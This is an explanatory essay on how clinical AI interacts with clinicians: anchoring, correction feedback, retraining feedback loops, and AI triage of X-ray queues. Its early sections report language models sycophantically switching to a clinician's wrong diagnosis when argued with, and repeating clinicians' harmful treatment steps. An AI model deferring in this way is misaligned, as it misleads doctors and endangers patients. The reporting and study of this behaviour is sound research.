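The model would have suggested some of these harmful steps even without the clinician's input. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but overall it suggested harmful steps hardly more often than without that input.

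The last column also shows what would survive a majority filter, which runs the model many times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The filter had a cost, since it discarded 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps and kept 73.1%. (The models never repeated the rest.)

I think the table makes the filter look better than it would be in a clinic. The middle column counts a step even if it appeared in only one run out of 20, and a doctor who ran the model once would probably not see that step. A step that appears in 60% of runs passes the filter, which raises the doctor's chance of seeing it from 60% to 100%. Filtering removes only errors that appear in few runs, and with GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps got through.

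An easier remedy is for clinicians to say they are unsure. The researchers tested this on three models by putting a short statement before the clinician's list. It began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case" and asked for an unbiased, independent analysis. With GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the statement reversed the drop in accuracy that the misleading list had caused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis slightly more often than it had from the case alone (73.0% against 70.5%). All three models still benefited from expert context.

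Since the statement did so little harm when the clinician was right, software could add it to every case. That seems better than relying on clinicians to add it, because those who most need it may feel quite sure of their answer. It is less clear whether the doubt or the renewed request for independence made the statement work. The statement was also less effective against the most dangerous suggestions. Under this and two similar prompts, the average share of potentially fatal steps that reappeared at least once fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%.

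### When the clinician argues back

Lopez and colleagues also tested open disagreement. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly.

| | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

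Suppose the doctor and the model disagree and one of them is right. Based on these figures, if GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's answer, the odds that the doctor is right increase by a factor of only 1.03 (100/97). If GPT-5 with reasoning switches, they increase by a factor of about 4.

A refusal to change its diagnosis means much less when it comes from GPT-5 with reasoning. The model kept its wrong diagnosis about 73% of the time and its right one about 93% of the time, so a refusal multiplies the odds that the doctor is right by roughly 0.8, which gives the doctor only weak grounds for backing down. Few doctors will know how readily their hospital's model changes its answer, though, and the arguments tested were short and well written, unlike much of what a busy clinician would type.

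### When two opinions are independent

Two opinions are independent if, among patients with the same illness, knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Return to the breathless patient, and suppose that pneumonia and embolism are equally likely in patients like her. The doctor is right 70% of the time whichever illness it is, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If they independently settle on pneumonia, the odds that they are right are

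(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 9.3 to 1, or about 90%.

Now suppose the AI copies the doctor half the time and otherwise works independently. It then agrees with the doctor in 90% of cases where the doctor is right and 60% where the doctor is wrong. The second fraction becomes 0.9 / 0.6, and the odds fall to 3.5 to 1.

| | Chance they are right when both say pneumonia | Share of the doctor's errors that the AI contradicts |
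|---|---|---|
| AI works independently | 90% | 80% |
| AI copies half the time | 78% | 40% |
| AI always copies | 70% | 0% |

If the doctor answers first and shows the AI that answer, the doctor may feel 90% sure when the AI agrees, though only 78% is justified. The larger loss for this patient is that the AI becomes half as likely to mention the clot, as the last column shows.

If the AI goes first, it works from the case alone and will probably suggest embolism. But the doctor may then anchor on the AI's answer, which again leaves only one independent opinion. Anchoring would help this patient but harm another for whom the AI is wrong. Trials have tested this danger directly by giving clinicians faulty AI advice.

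Neither order guarantees two independent opinions. It is better for the doctor to write down an answer, have the AI answer from the case alone, and then compare the two. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who went first wrote down their answers but pasted them into the AI along with the case. For models that copy readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before entering any of the clinician's reasoning.

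The doctor and the AI can make the same error even when each answers without seeing the other's answer. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may record the cough and fever but never check the patient's calves for signs of a clot. The AI then reads notes that suggest pneumonia, and changing its prompt cannot supply the missing information.

Combining diagnoses that physicians and AI make separately seems to improve accuracy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five LLMs 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed online. They then merged the lists of diagnoses with a formula that gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. Groups that mixed physicians and LLMs were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only LLMs. When an LLM left out the right diagnosis, an individual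 physician had listed it 30–38% of the time, depending on the LLM. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses that physicians would catch.

### What happens after a correction

A hospital patient needs a series of decisions, so feedback on one of them can affect the next. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, studied this by replaying 300 cases in stages. At each checkpoint, the AI received only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions. It did not see the real clinicians' opinions. It had to propose diagnoses, tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

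The first of two audits checked whether the AI's decisions during each run were safe. Three raters with clinical backgrounds scored each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, without knowing which system had made it, and a senior physician settled large disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if it carried a credible risk of at least moderate harm, such as a treatment delay that lets the patient deteriorate.

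| Source of cases | Acceptable final diagnoses reached through at least one potentially unsafe decision |
|---|---|
| Cardiology admissions, Chinese teaching hospital | 55.2% |
| Cardiology admissions, US database (MIMIC-IV) | 76.2% |
| Teaching cases, several specialties (ASCENT) | 39.6% |

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action. A score based only on the final diagnosis would miss such failures. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

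The three percentages are not a fair ranking of the sources. Longer cases offer more chances to go wrong, and the US cases averaged 5.8 checkpoints against 2.7 for the teaching cases. Privacy rules also barred the researchers from using commercially hosted models on the US records, so the 76.2% comes entirely from systems they could run themselves and can't be applied to the strongest models. The audit didn't score the doctors who treated these patients, so it's unclear whether the AI was less safe than ordinary care.

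The second audit tested corrections. An LLM judge identified the first error in each run. The researchers then froze everything up to that point and continued the run in separate branches, which differed only in the feedback that the AI received. Raters assessed 150 of these errors, seeing the branches in random order and without labels:

| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
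|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection ("reconsider") | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection fixed hardly any more errors than no feedback. If software gives clinicians only "accept" and "reject" buttons, rejecting an output stops it from taking effect, but the AI's next output will probably contain the same mistake. The structured correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason. The same content in ordinary prose worked about as well (72.6%), so clinicians would not need to fill in a form.

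The new problems are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI keeps following corrections after new results have made them outdated. For example, a doctor might tell the AI on Monday to start a blood thinner, and on Tuesday the AI might continue the drug even though a new test shows bleeding. Consistent with this, claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection. By a rough calculation, though, these claims account for only about 4 of the 10.5 points between the two groups. Something else must explain the rest, if the gap is really that large (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1 points).

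Correcting the AI was still better than just rejecting its answer. In 39.6% of runs with a structured correction, the AI fixed the error, made a defensible next decision and avoided new potentially unsafe problems for two checkpoints. After a bare rejection it fixed only 24.8% of errors, so it can't have met all three conditions as often. But a clinician who stopped checking after correcting the AI would miss many new problems.

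It's uncertain how well this carries over to corrections from real clinicians, because a model drafted the corrections in the audit. Raters considered 72% of them clinically valid and thought 9% introduced a risk of their own. They confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed errors, although the results for those 84 were similar to the results for the full set. They often disagreed about harm, with an agreement score of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. I therefore trust the comparison between branches, which the same people rated, more than any single percentage.

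The AI's decisions also can't change what happens in a replayed case. If the AI ordered a scan that the real doctors never ordered, no result came back. If it failed to start a drug, the patient in the record may have received the drug anyway. No live patient was exposed to the AI's decisions, and no nurse or pharmacist could question them, so the audits measure how risky the decisions looked to clinicians rather than how many patients they would have hurt.

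## How clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes change the AI

Across-case feedback, in which one patient's care changes the AI for later patients, often works through medical records. With a model that predicts kidney failure, the cycle might go like this:

1. The model gives a patient a high risk.
2. A doctor responds by stopping a drug that is hard on the kidneys.
3. The kidneys recover.
4. The record now pairs worrying early blood tests with a good outcome.
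5. Developers retrain the model on such records, or recalibrate it, which means adjusting its probabilities to match recent outcomes.

Clinicians give some feedback deliberately. They correct a wrong label on a scan, override a recommendation and say why, or rate the AI's answers, as with the thumbs-up ratings collected in Kenya.

Most feedback is probably unintended. When a nurse gives fluids to raise a patient's blood pressure, the fluids also change the recorded outcome. Doctors also decide which tests to order, and therefore what information the model has. Unintended feedback is harder to handle because nobody marks it as feedback.

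### When a useful alarm switches itself off

Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of a serious complication without treatment. Treatment halves the risk. The alarm sounds above 30%, doctors treat only when it sounds, and each retraining uses only the latest records:

| Version of the model | Estimated risk | Alarm | Complications per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model yet | none | No | 40 |
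| First version | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 |

The first version of the model prevents 20 complications. The patients then look safer in the records, so the retrained model puts them below the alarm threshold, doctors stop treating them, and the 20 complications return. The next retraining brings the alarm back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the risks of continually retraining models that influence outcomes. The swings would be smaller in real hospitals, because developers usually keep some older records and many doctors would treat such patients without an alarm.

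The retrained model's 20% isn't wrong, exactly. It is the correct risk for patients whose doctors receive the alarm. In general, a model trained on hospital records estimates

risk under current care = p × R(treated) + (1 − p) × R(untreated)

where p is the share of similar patients whom clinicians currently treat, and each R is the risk with or without treatment. (This assumes that clinicians don't pick out the sicker ones among patients who look alike to the model.) In the example, the answer is 40% if doctors treat nobody, 30% if they treat half and 20% if they treat everyone. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the two separate risks on the right-hand side, and retraining on outcomes alone provides only their average.

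The first version can appear inaccurate even if nobody retrains it. It predicts 40 complications, but the hospital sees only 20 because clinicians act on its predictions, so in an ordinary accuracy check it would seem to overestimate risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a "victim of its own success" and warn that clinicians may stop trusting it because it works.

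### When a prediction makes itself true

Withholding treatment from patients with a poor prognosis can instead make the AI's predictions self-fulfilling. In an early version of this problem, described in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), a model predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, doctors give them palliative instead of curative treatment, and the resulting deaths reinforce the prediction.

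Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example from intensive care. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then estimates their chance at 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save some patients like these, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer gives them ECMO.

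This loop is harder to detect than an alarm that switches itself off, because the model seems to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the model can even seem to improve. In the paper's example, a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

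The table below adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. AUROC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| | Slow-growing: alive at 6 months | Fast-growing: alive at 6 months | AUROC |
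|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Using the model leads to 20 more deaths and raises its AUROC. But AUROC would also rise if the hospital had previously treated nobody and the treatment helped the patients the model selected, so a rise doesn't always mean harm. To interpret a change in AUROC, the hospital has to know whom it treated before it adopted the model and whether the treatment works for them.

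Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, a model whose probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes. If the model predicted a 40% risk of a complication for a group of patients, and 40% of them still have it, then acting on the prediction didn't help. Stable calibration may therefore be a sign of failure in a model meant to change outcomes, although hospitals commonly treat it as a sign that a model is working well.

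### Simulations of repeated retraining

The main simulation studies date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now outdated, but newer models trained on the same kind of records would have the same problem.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling loop with 31,269 intensive care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor believed it, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome to death. The false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, started at 20% and rose with each update. AUROC stayed almost flat because it depends on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold.

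When the model's predictions influenced the records later used to update it, a model trained on the earliest records and never updated did better than one updated every year. Without that feedback, updating was better. Doctors who sometimes ignored the model slowed the damage, so overrides can protect the training data as well as the patient.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mostly studied how successful treatment affects a model, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In one test, treatment prevented death in only 5% of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged. After one retraining, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With sensitivity held at 90%, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance then roughly levelled off.

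The small number of saved lives may not explain all of the damage, because the simulation also assumed that staff neglect killed 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk. If about 10% of all patients die, neglect changes about 0.4% of patients' records, nearly as many as successful treatment does (0.45%). Deaths among patients who look healthy are especially disruptive, since a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold to include them. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does harm even without neglect, but the fall to 0.27 reflects both effects.

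One model can also degrade the training data for another. In one set of training records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed kidney injury. When a simulated kidney model averted half of the kidney injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. A mortality model trained on the altered records had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63.

The peer-reviewed version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports a specificity loss of 9% to 39% after one retraining. It also notes that hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how well the treatment will work. The simulations show that the loop can do serious damage, but they don't measure how often this happens in real hospitals.

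### BEACON and the missing blood test

Clinicians can change a model's output without anyone retraining the model. BEACON, an AI model in the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) covers 114 days of its use, recorded with MedLog, a standard format for recording each run of a model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback.

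Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In the study, the rate of lactate testing was 74% in the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, compared with 60% in periods without an alarm. After adjustment for the time since the last test, an alarm was associated with a 1.84 times higher rate of testing (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

Doctors may have ordered these tests because of the alarm or because they noticed the deterioration themselves. The log doesn't show which, but either way the extra results become inputs for BEACON's next predictions.

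More worryingly, among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than 2 hours old but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors test patients they are worried about, so the model partly used a recent test as a sign of concern. If the score falls only because no one has repeated the test, a doctor could easily mistake this for improvement.

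These two findings suggest a possible loop in which a low score leads to fewer tests, and having fewer tests lowers the score further. The Bern study did not test for this loop directly. BEACON's developers had already checked for this kind of bias and found only a minor effect, but they excluded the times when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

The team also used the log to check deliberate feedback from clinicians, who had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. It found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and that patients who later deteriorated had about as many of these as patients who stayed stable. The team addressed the complaint without any retraining by no longer sending first-hour alarms to doctors, who are usually at the bedside then anyway.

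Other models depend even more on what clinicians do. A model can predict well by detecting signs that doctors are already worried, but its predictions then give those doctors little new information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative and care-team activity data, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. The AUROC of one early sepsis-alert model fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun planning treatment, although an updated version lost only about 0.02 in a similar test.

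### What overrides can teach

Deliberate feedback looks like the cleaner source, since a clinician who overrides an AI has actually considered its advice. There is also plenty of it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They argue that developers should treat overrides as training data and sort them by cause:

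- Context. The doctor knows something that isn't in the chart, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug. The model needs that information.
- Judgement. The doctor has the same information and disagrees. This is direct evidence against the recommendation.
- Workflow. The doctor agrees but has no time today. Developers should ignore this override.
- Protocol. The clinic requires a specialist's approval first. The model needs to take the rule into account.
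- Capability. The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. The clinician needs support, and the model should stay as it is.

Confusing these causes can make a model worse. Suppose an AI correctly recommends a heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors override it because they have never started a patient on that drug. A system that follows the majority would stop recommending it, which Singh and colleagues call "suppression bias". Money can also distort overrides, since a clinic paid per visit has a reason to refer the patient elsewhere instead of starting the drug. Acceptances can be unreliable evidence too, since a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought adds almost no information by accepting one more.

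Their proposed solution gives more weight to clinicians who are good at the task in question. The probability that a clinician prefers their own choice to the AI's is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better the clinician's choice really is and β rises with the clinician's skill. If d is 1, a clinician with a β of 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time, and one with a β of 3 does so 95% of the time. An override by the more skilled clinician is therefore much stronger evidence that the AI was wrong.

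Skill is hard to measure because clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so the system has to infer both the cause and the clinician's ability from patterns in the data. A doctor who often disagrees with the AI for good reasons might get a low skill rating, and the system would then discount the corrections that would improve it most. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude developed the framework during a live deployment but had not yet reported a test of its predictions.

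Patients' later outcomes can reveal some mistaken overrides. Noori and colleagues also logged alerts from a model in Vietnam that warns when tetanus is getting worse. For one patient, a clinician confirmed eight alerts as signs of severe disease. The clinician dismissed another five or marked them as uncertain, but those five came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe grade. Training on the clinician's immediate reactions would have taught the model to suppress some of its earliest warnings.

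Alert overrides are also biased in a way that better labels can't fix. Clinicians can override an alert only if the AI raises one, so overrides can reveal false alarms but not missed patients. A model that learns only from overrides can therefore learn to raise fewer alerts, but not to find the patients it missed. Corrected diagnoses help only with patients whom someone eventually diagnoses correctly. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how research on diagnosed cases shapes later diagnosis, so the types of patients doctors tend to miss remain easy to miss.

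### Keeping some patients outside the loop

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's scores for some patients and retrain it only on data from those patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine this approach in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Doctors treat these patients as usual, with every treatment available, but without seeing a score. The retrained model then estimates risk under ordinary care without the AI. If the group is chosen at random, comparing it with everyone else also shows whether the scores help patients.

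Withholding the alarm may harm the patients in the group. In the earlier example, withholding it for 10 of the 100 patients would lead to 4 complications among them instead of 2. Those two extra complications are a real harm, but a much smaller one than the 20 extra complications that would occur if retraining switched the alarm off for everyone.

Ten patients are also far too few to show whether the risk of complications exceeds the 30% threshold. If 4 of them have complications, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 12% to 74%. With 40 complications among 100 patients, it would run from about 30% to 50%. Real models do better because they combine information from different kinds of patients, but a rare complication could still require a large group.

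Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the group:

| Who goes without scores | Advantage | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of patients | Represents everyone | Patients have not consented |
| Whole hospitals or areas, chosen at random | Same care for everyone in one place | Care depends on where patients live, and the areas may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Patients consent | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be less accurate |

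Some researchers lean towards withholding scores from a random sample of patients, because a model that gets worse harms every later patient. They also accept that withholding a score may be wrong, even from volunteers, if going without it could cause serious harm. The more lives an alarm saves, the more it distorts the records, and the harder it is to justify withholding it from anyone. Withholding scores therefore probably suits slow decisions, such as who should take a statin, better than alarms in intensive care.

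### Modelling and recording what clinicians did

Causal modelling is meant to provide the same information without withholding anything. The model estimates two risks, one with treatment and one without. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients, and 16 of those 80 have complications. Of the 20 left untreated, 8 have complications. Retraining on outcomes alone gives an average risk of 24% and switches the alarm off. A model that also takes into account who received treatment can estimate the risks separately, at 20% with treatment and 40% without.

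This works only if the treated and untreated patients were otherwise similar. If doctors chose not to treat the 20 who looked healthiest, perhaps only 4 of them would have complications. Both groups would then have a 20% risk, and the treatment would appear to do nothing. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression. If doctors treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated patients to learn from. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer data from randomised trials for such models, although trials are slow and costly.

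An option that takes fewer resources is to give the model its own past predictions as an input. In simulations, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that this can greatly improve accuracy, but the effect on patients depends heavily on the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A system built to maximise accuracy may recommend too much or too little treatment, because making outcomes easier to predict raises accuracy whether or not those outcomes are good.

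Vaid and colleagues tested two simple corrections: marking patients whose care a prediction had changed, and removing them from the training data. Neither fully restored the lost specificity. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, however, removing every patient the model had flagged worked nearly as well as removing only the incorrect labels. This is probably because only flagged patients had altered outcomes in that simulation, whereas Vaid and colleagues also altered outcomes for neglected patients the model had never flagged.

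All these methods need a record of what the model predicted and what the clinician then did, which logs such as MedLog provide. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking affected patients promptly. Logs take up storage and contain sensitive data about patients and staff. More fundamentally, they record events but not reasons. Chislett and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how much a risk score contributed to a surgeon's decision to operate, and the Bern log could not show whether alarms caused the extra blood tests. Logging is probably still worth doing, but it doesn't repair a model by itself.

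### Freezing a model or updating it

A hospital could avoid the retraining problem by never retraining the model. In the example of the 100 patients, it would keep issuing alerts and preventing 20 complications, as long as nobody withdrew it because it seemed to overestimate risk.

But patients and treatments change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) compared versions of a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission, using data from 2018 to 2023. The frozen version had an average AUROC of 0.875, and the version retrained every six months had 0.893. Retraining every three months was no better (0.892). The difference was small, and the frozen model got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022, so updating may help most after a sudden change such as a pandemic. Freezing a model also doesn't protect it from the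 effects of missing tests, since BEACON's scores fell without any retraining.

Freezing a model can also do damage that AUROC doesn't show. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study in which kidney injury models continued to rank patients well while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true risks. Updating can cause what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new data gets worse at rare conditions that it used to handle. In the 2023 retraining simulation, no update strategy worked everywhere. The researchers recommend testing each strategy in a simulation at each hospital before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

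An update that improves a model's average accuracy can still cause trouble for clinicians, who have learned from experience when to trust the old version. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) introduced a compatibility measure to check for this. It uses pairs of patients in which one had the complication and the other didn't. Compatibility is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new one also ranks correctly. For example, if the old model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and the new one keeps 76 of those and fixes 10 of the other 20, accuracy rises to 86% and compatibility is 95%. The 4 new mistakes are in cases where clinicians had reason to trust the model. An exact copy of the old model would score 100% and fix nothing, so high compatibility isn't enough on its own.

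An overall compatibility score can also miss harm to a particular group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used 78,475 visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model for emergency patients, some of whom had no results yet. The 20% of patients with the highest scores went on an alert list. Overall, the updated model flagged more of the patients who needed admission. But among those without laboratory results, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old inputs. The drop was similar at a second hospital, from 22.6% to 4.9%.

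Doctors tend to test sicker patients, so missing results probably counted as a sign of good health, much as old lactate results did in Bern. Training methods that preserved the ranking among untested patients helped only a little, because those patients still competed for alerts with tested patients who now scored higher. Setting a separate alert threshold for untested patients recovered most or all of the loss, with almost no drawbacks.

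These checks compare rankings and alert lists, so they measure trust only indirectly. A direct test would measure whether clinicians who were used to the old version still know when to override the new one.

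## When faster AI output leads to faster care

Software can analyse a chest X-ray in seconds, but a patient with lung cancer may still wait weeks for a diagnosis. Whether AI makes care faster depends on which part of the wait one measures: reading time, turnaround time and time to treatment each cover a different part. A fourth measure, the length of the whole pathway, runs from the first test to a confirmed diagnosis or an all-clear, so it includes people who never need treatment.

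These measures differ greatly in size. The reading time in the table below comes from Sridharan and colleagues' study of radiologists in Singapore, and is for reading without AI. The other figures come from LungIMPACT, an English trial reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). These figures are for patients whose X-rays the AI did not move up the queue.

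| Measure | What it covers here | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Opening the X-ray to finishing the report | 2 minutes |
| Turnaround time | X-ray to finished report | 47 hours |
| Whole pathway | X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days |
| Time to treatment | X-ray to start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days |

Taking a minute off one reading barely shortens that patient's 46-day wait, but it can still help other people because everyone further back in the queue waits a minute less.

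### Four premises behind the speed claim

The argument that faster AI output leads to faster care needs four things to be true:

1. The AI's output arrives before a clinician would have looked at the case.
2. Someone acts on it.
3. The later steps, such as further scans and clinic appointments, have capacity.
4. Checking the output and dealing with false alarms takes less time than the AI saves.

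Early output helps most where scans or samples sit unread for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the head fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026) covers 848 cases in Wales, where the median wait for a routine report reached 26 working days at the slowest site. Six of the 40 cancers were in the routine queue. In a simulation, the software flagged all six on the first day, and 23 of its 63 cancer alerts were false. No pathologist worked through the reordered list, so this result is an upper limit on the waiting the alerts could remove.

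The way software presents a result can also affect whether someone acts on it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) summarises Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut it by 7.6%. A radiologist who opens whatever is at the top of the list follows the new order without extra effort, but has to interrupt other work to follow a notification. The average time saved for bleeding in the head was 4.3 minutes, so a drop from 512 minutes to 19 is far from typical.

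The capacity to act quickly on AI output varies a lot between diseases. Teams treating strokes or sepsis can often act within the hour, but an outpatient with a suspicious chest X-ray needs a CT scan (a more detailed X-ray scan), a clinic appointment and usually a biopsy.

False alarms use up some of the time saved. Suppose 12 flagged scans are waiting in random order, only one shows a real emergency, and each takes six minutes to read. The emergency then waits behind an average of 5.5 false alarms, which take 33 minutes to read.

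### Reordering a queue mostly moves the delay

If eight scans are in a queue and each takes six minutes to read, the radiologist will open the eighth after 42 minutes. If the AI moves that scan to the front, its patient waits 42 minutes less and the other seven each wait six minutes longer, so the total wait stays the same.

Moving a patient up the queue still helps overall if a minute's delay does more harm to that patient than to the average patient who moves down. This is clearly true when a patient with a collapsed lung moves ahead of seven patients having routine check-ups. But a hospital that reports only the waits of flagged patients will show a saving of 42 minutes without the 42 minutes added in total to the other seven patients' waits.

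The hospital needs more readers or shorter readings to reduce the total waiting time. If AI cut each reading from six minutes to five, the eighth patient would wait 35 minutes instead of 42, and nobody would wait longer than before.

The Hamburg simulation by Baltruschat and colleagues shows the same shift on a larger scale. The sorting that sped up reports on collapsed lungs also raised the average wait for normal X-rays from 80 minutes to 114. A perfect classifier raised it further, to 132 minutes, because every abnormal X-ray correctly went ahead of the normal ones.

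The danger of reading flagged scans first is that an urgent scan the AI wrongly ranks low will wait longer. If a radiologist reads ten scans an hour and six newly flagged ones arrive every hour, only four readings an hour are left for unflagged scans. An unflagged scan with 20 other unflagged scans ahead of it would then wait five hours, instead of the two it would wait if scans were read in order of arrival. If ten flagged scans arrived every hour, the radiologist would never reach it.

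A maximum-wait rule, like the one in the Hamburg simulation, limits this danger for less urgent findings as well as for collapsed lungs. The software missed about half of all masses, which can be tumours, and the longest wait for a report on a mass rose from 15 to 26 hours. The rule reduced that wait to 22 hours.

If the limit is shorter than the usual wait, nearly every scan reaches it and the list goes back to first in, first out, but if it is very long, a misranked emergency is read too late to help the patient. A hospital could sensibly set different limits for inpatients and outpatients, since a day's delay matters much more for some patients than for others.

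### LungIMPACT: earlier reports, the same wait for a diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested reordering on real patients. It analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff requested at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly selected days, the software notified the worklist of suspected abnormal X-rays so that staff could report them immediately. On the other days, it sent no notifications.

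The same software, qXR, analysed every X-ray in both groups, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. The trial therefore isolates the effect of prioritisation, but it can't show how either group would have compared with hospitals without AI.

| Median time from X-ray to | No prioritisation | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
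| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in time to report was too large for chance to easily explain. The typical CT scan came later than the typical cancer diagnosis because the two rows describe different groups of people. The trial counted 13,347 CT scans, many done months later for unrelated reasons, and only 558 people had lung cancer.

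The median report came 12.9 hours sooner, about 1.2% of the 46-day pathway. Even an instant report would have saved only 47 hours, or 4.3%. Speeding up the report could hardly have shortened the pathway much unless it also shortened the steps that followed.

The 1.2% is a rough figure that could be too low or too high. It comes from all the X-rays, but the software rated about 90% of X-rays from people with lung cancer as abnormal, so these patients probably gained more than average. On the other hand, X-rays from different days may share a backlog. If a flagged X-ray from Tuesday overtakes an unprioritised one from Monday, part of the 12.9-hour gap is delay shifted from one group to the other. Prioritising every day would then save less time than the trial suggests.

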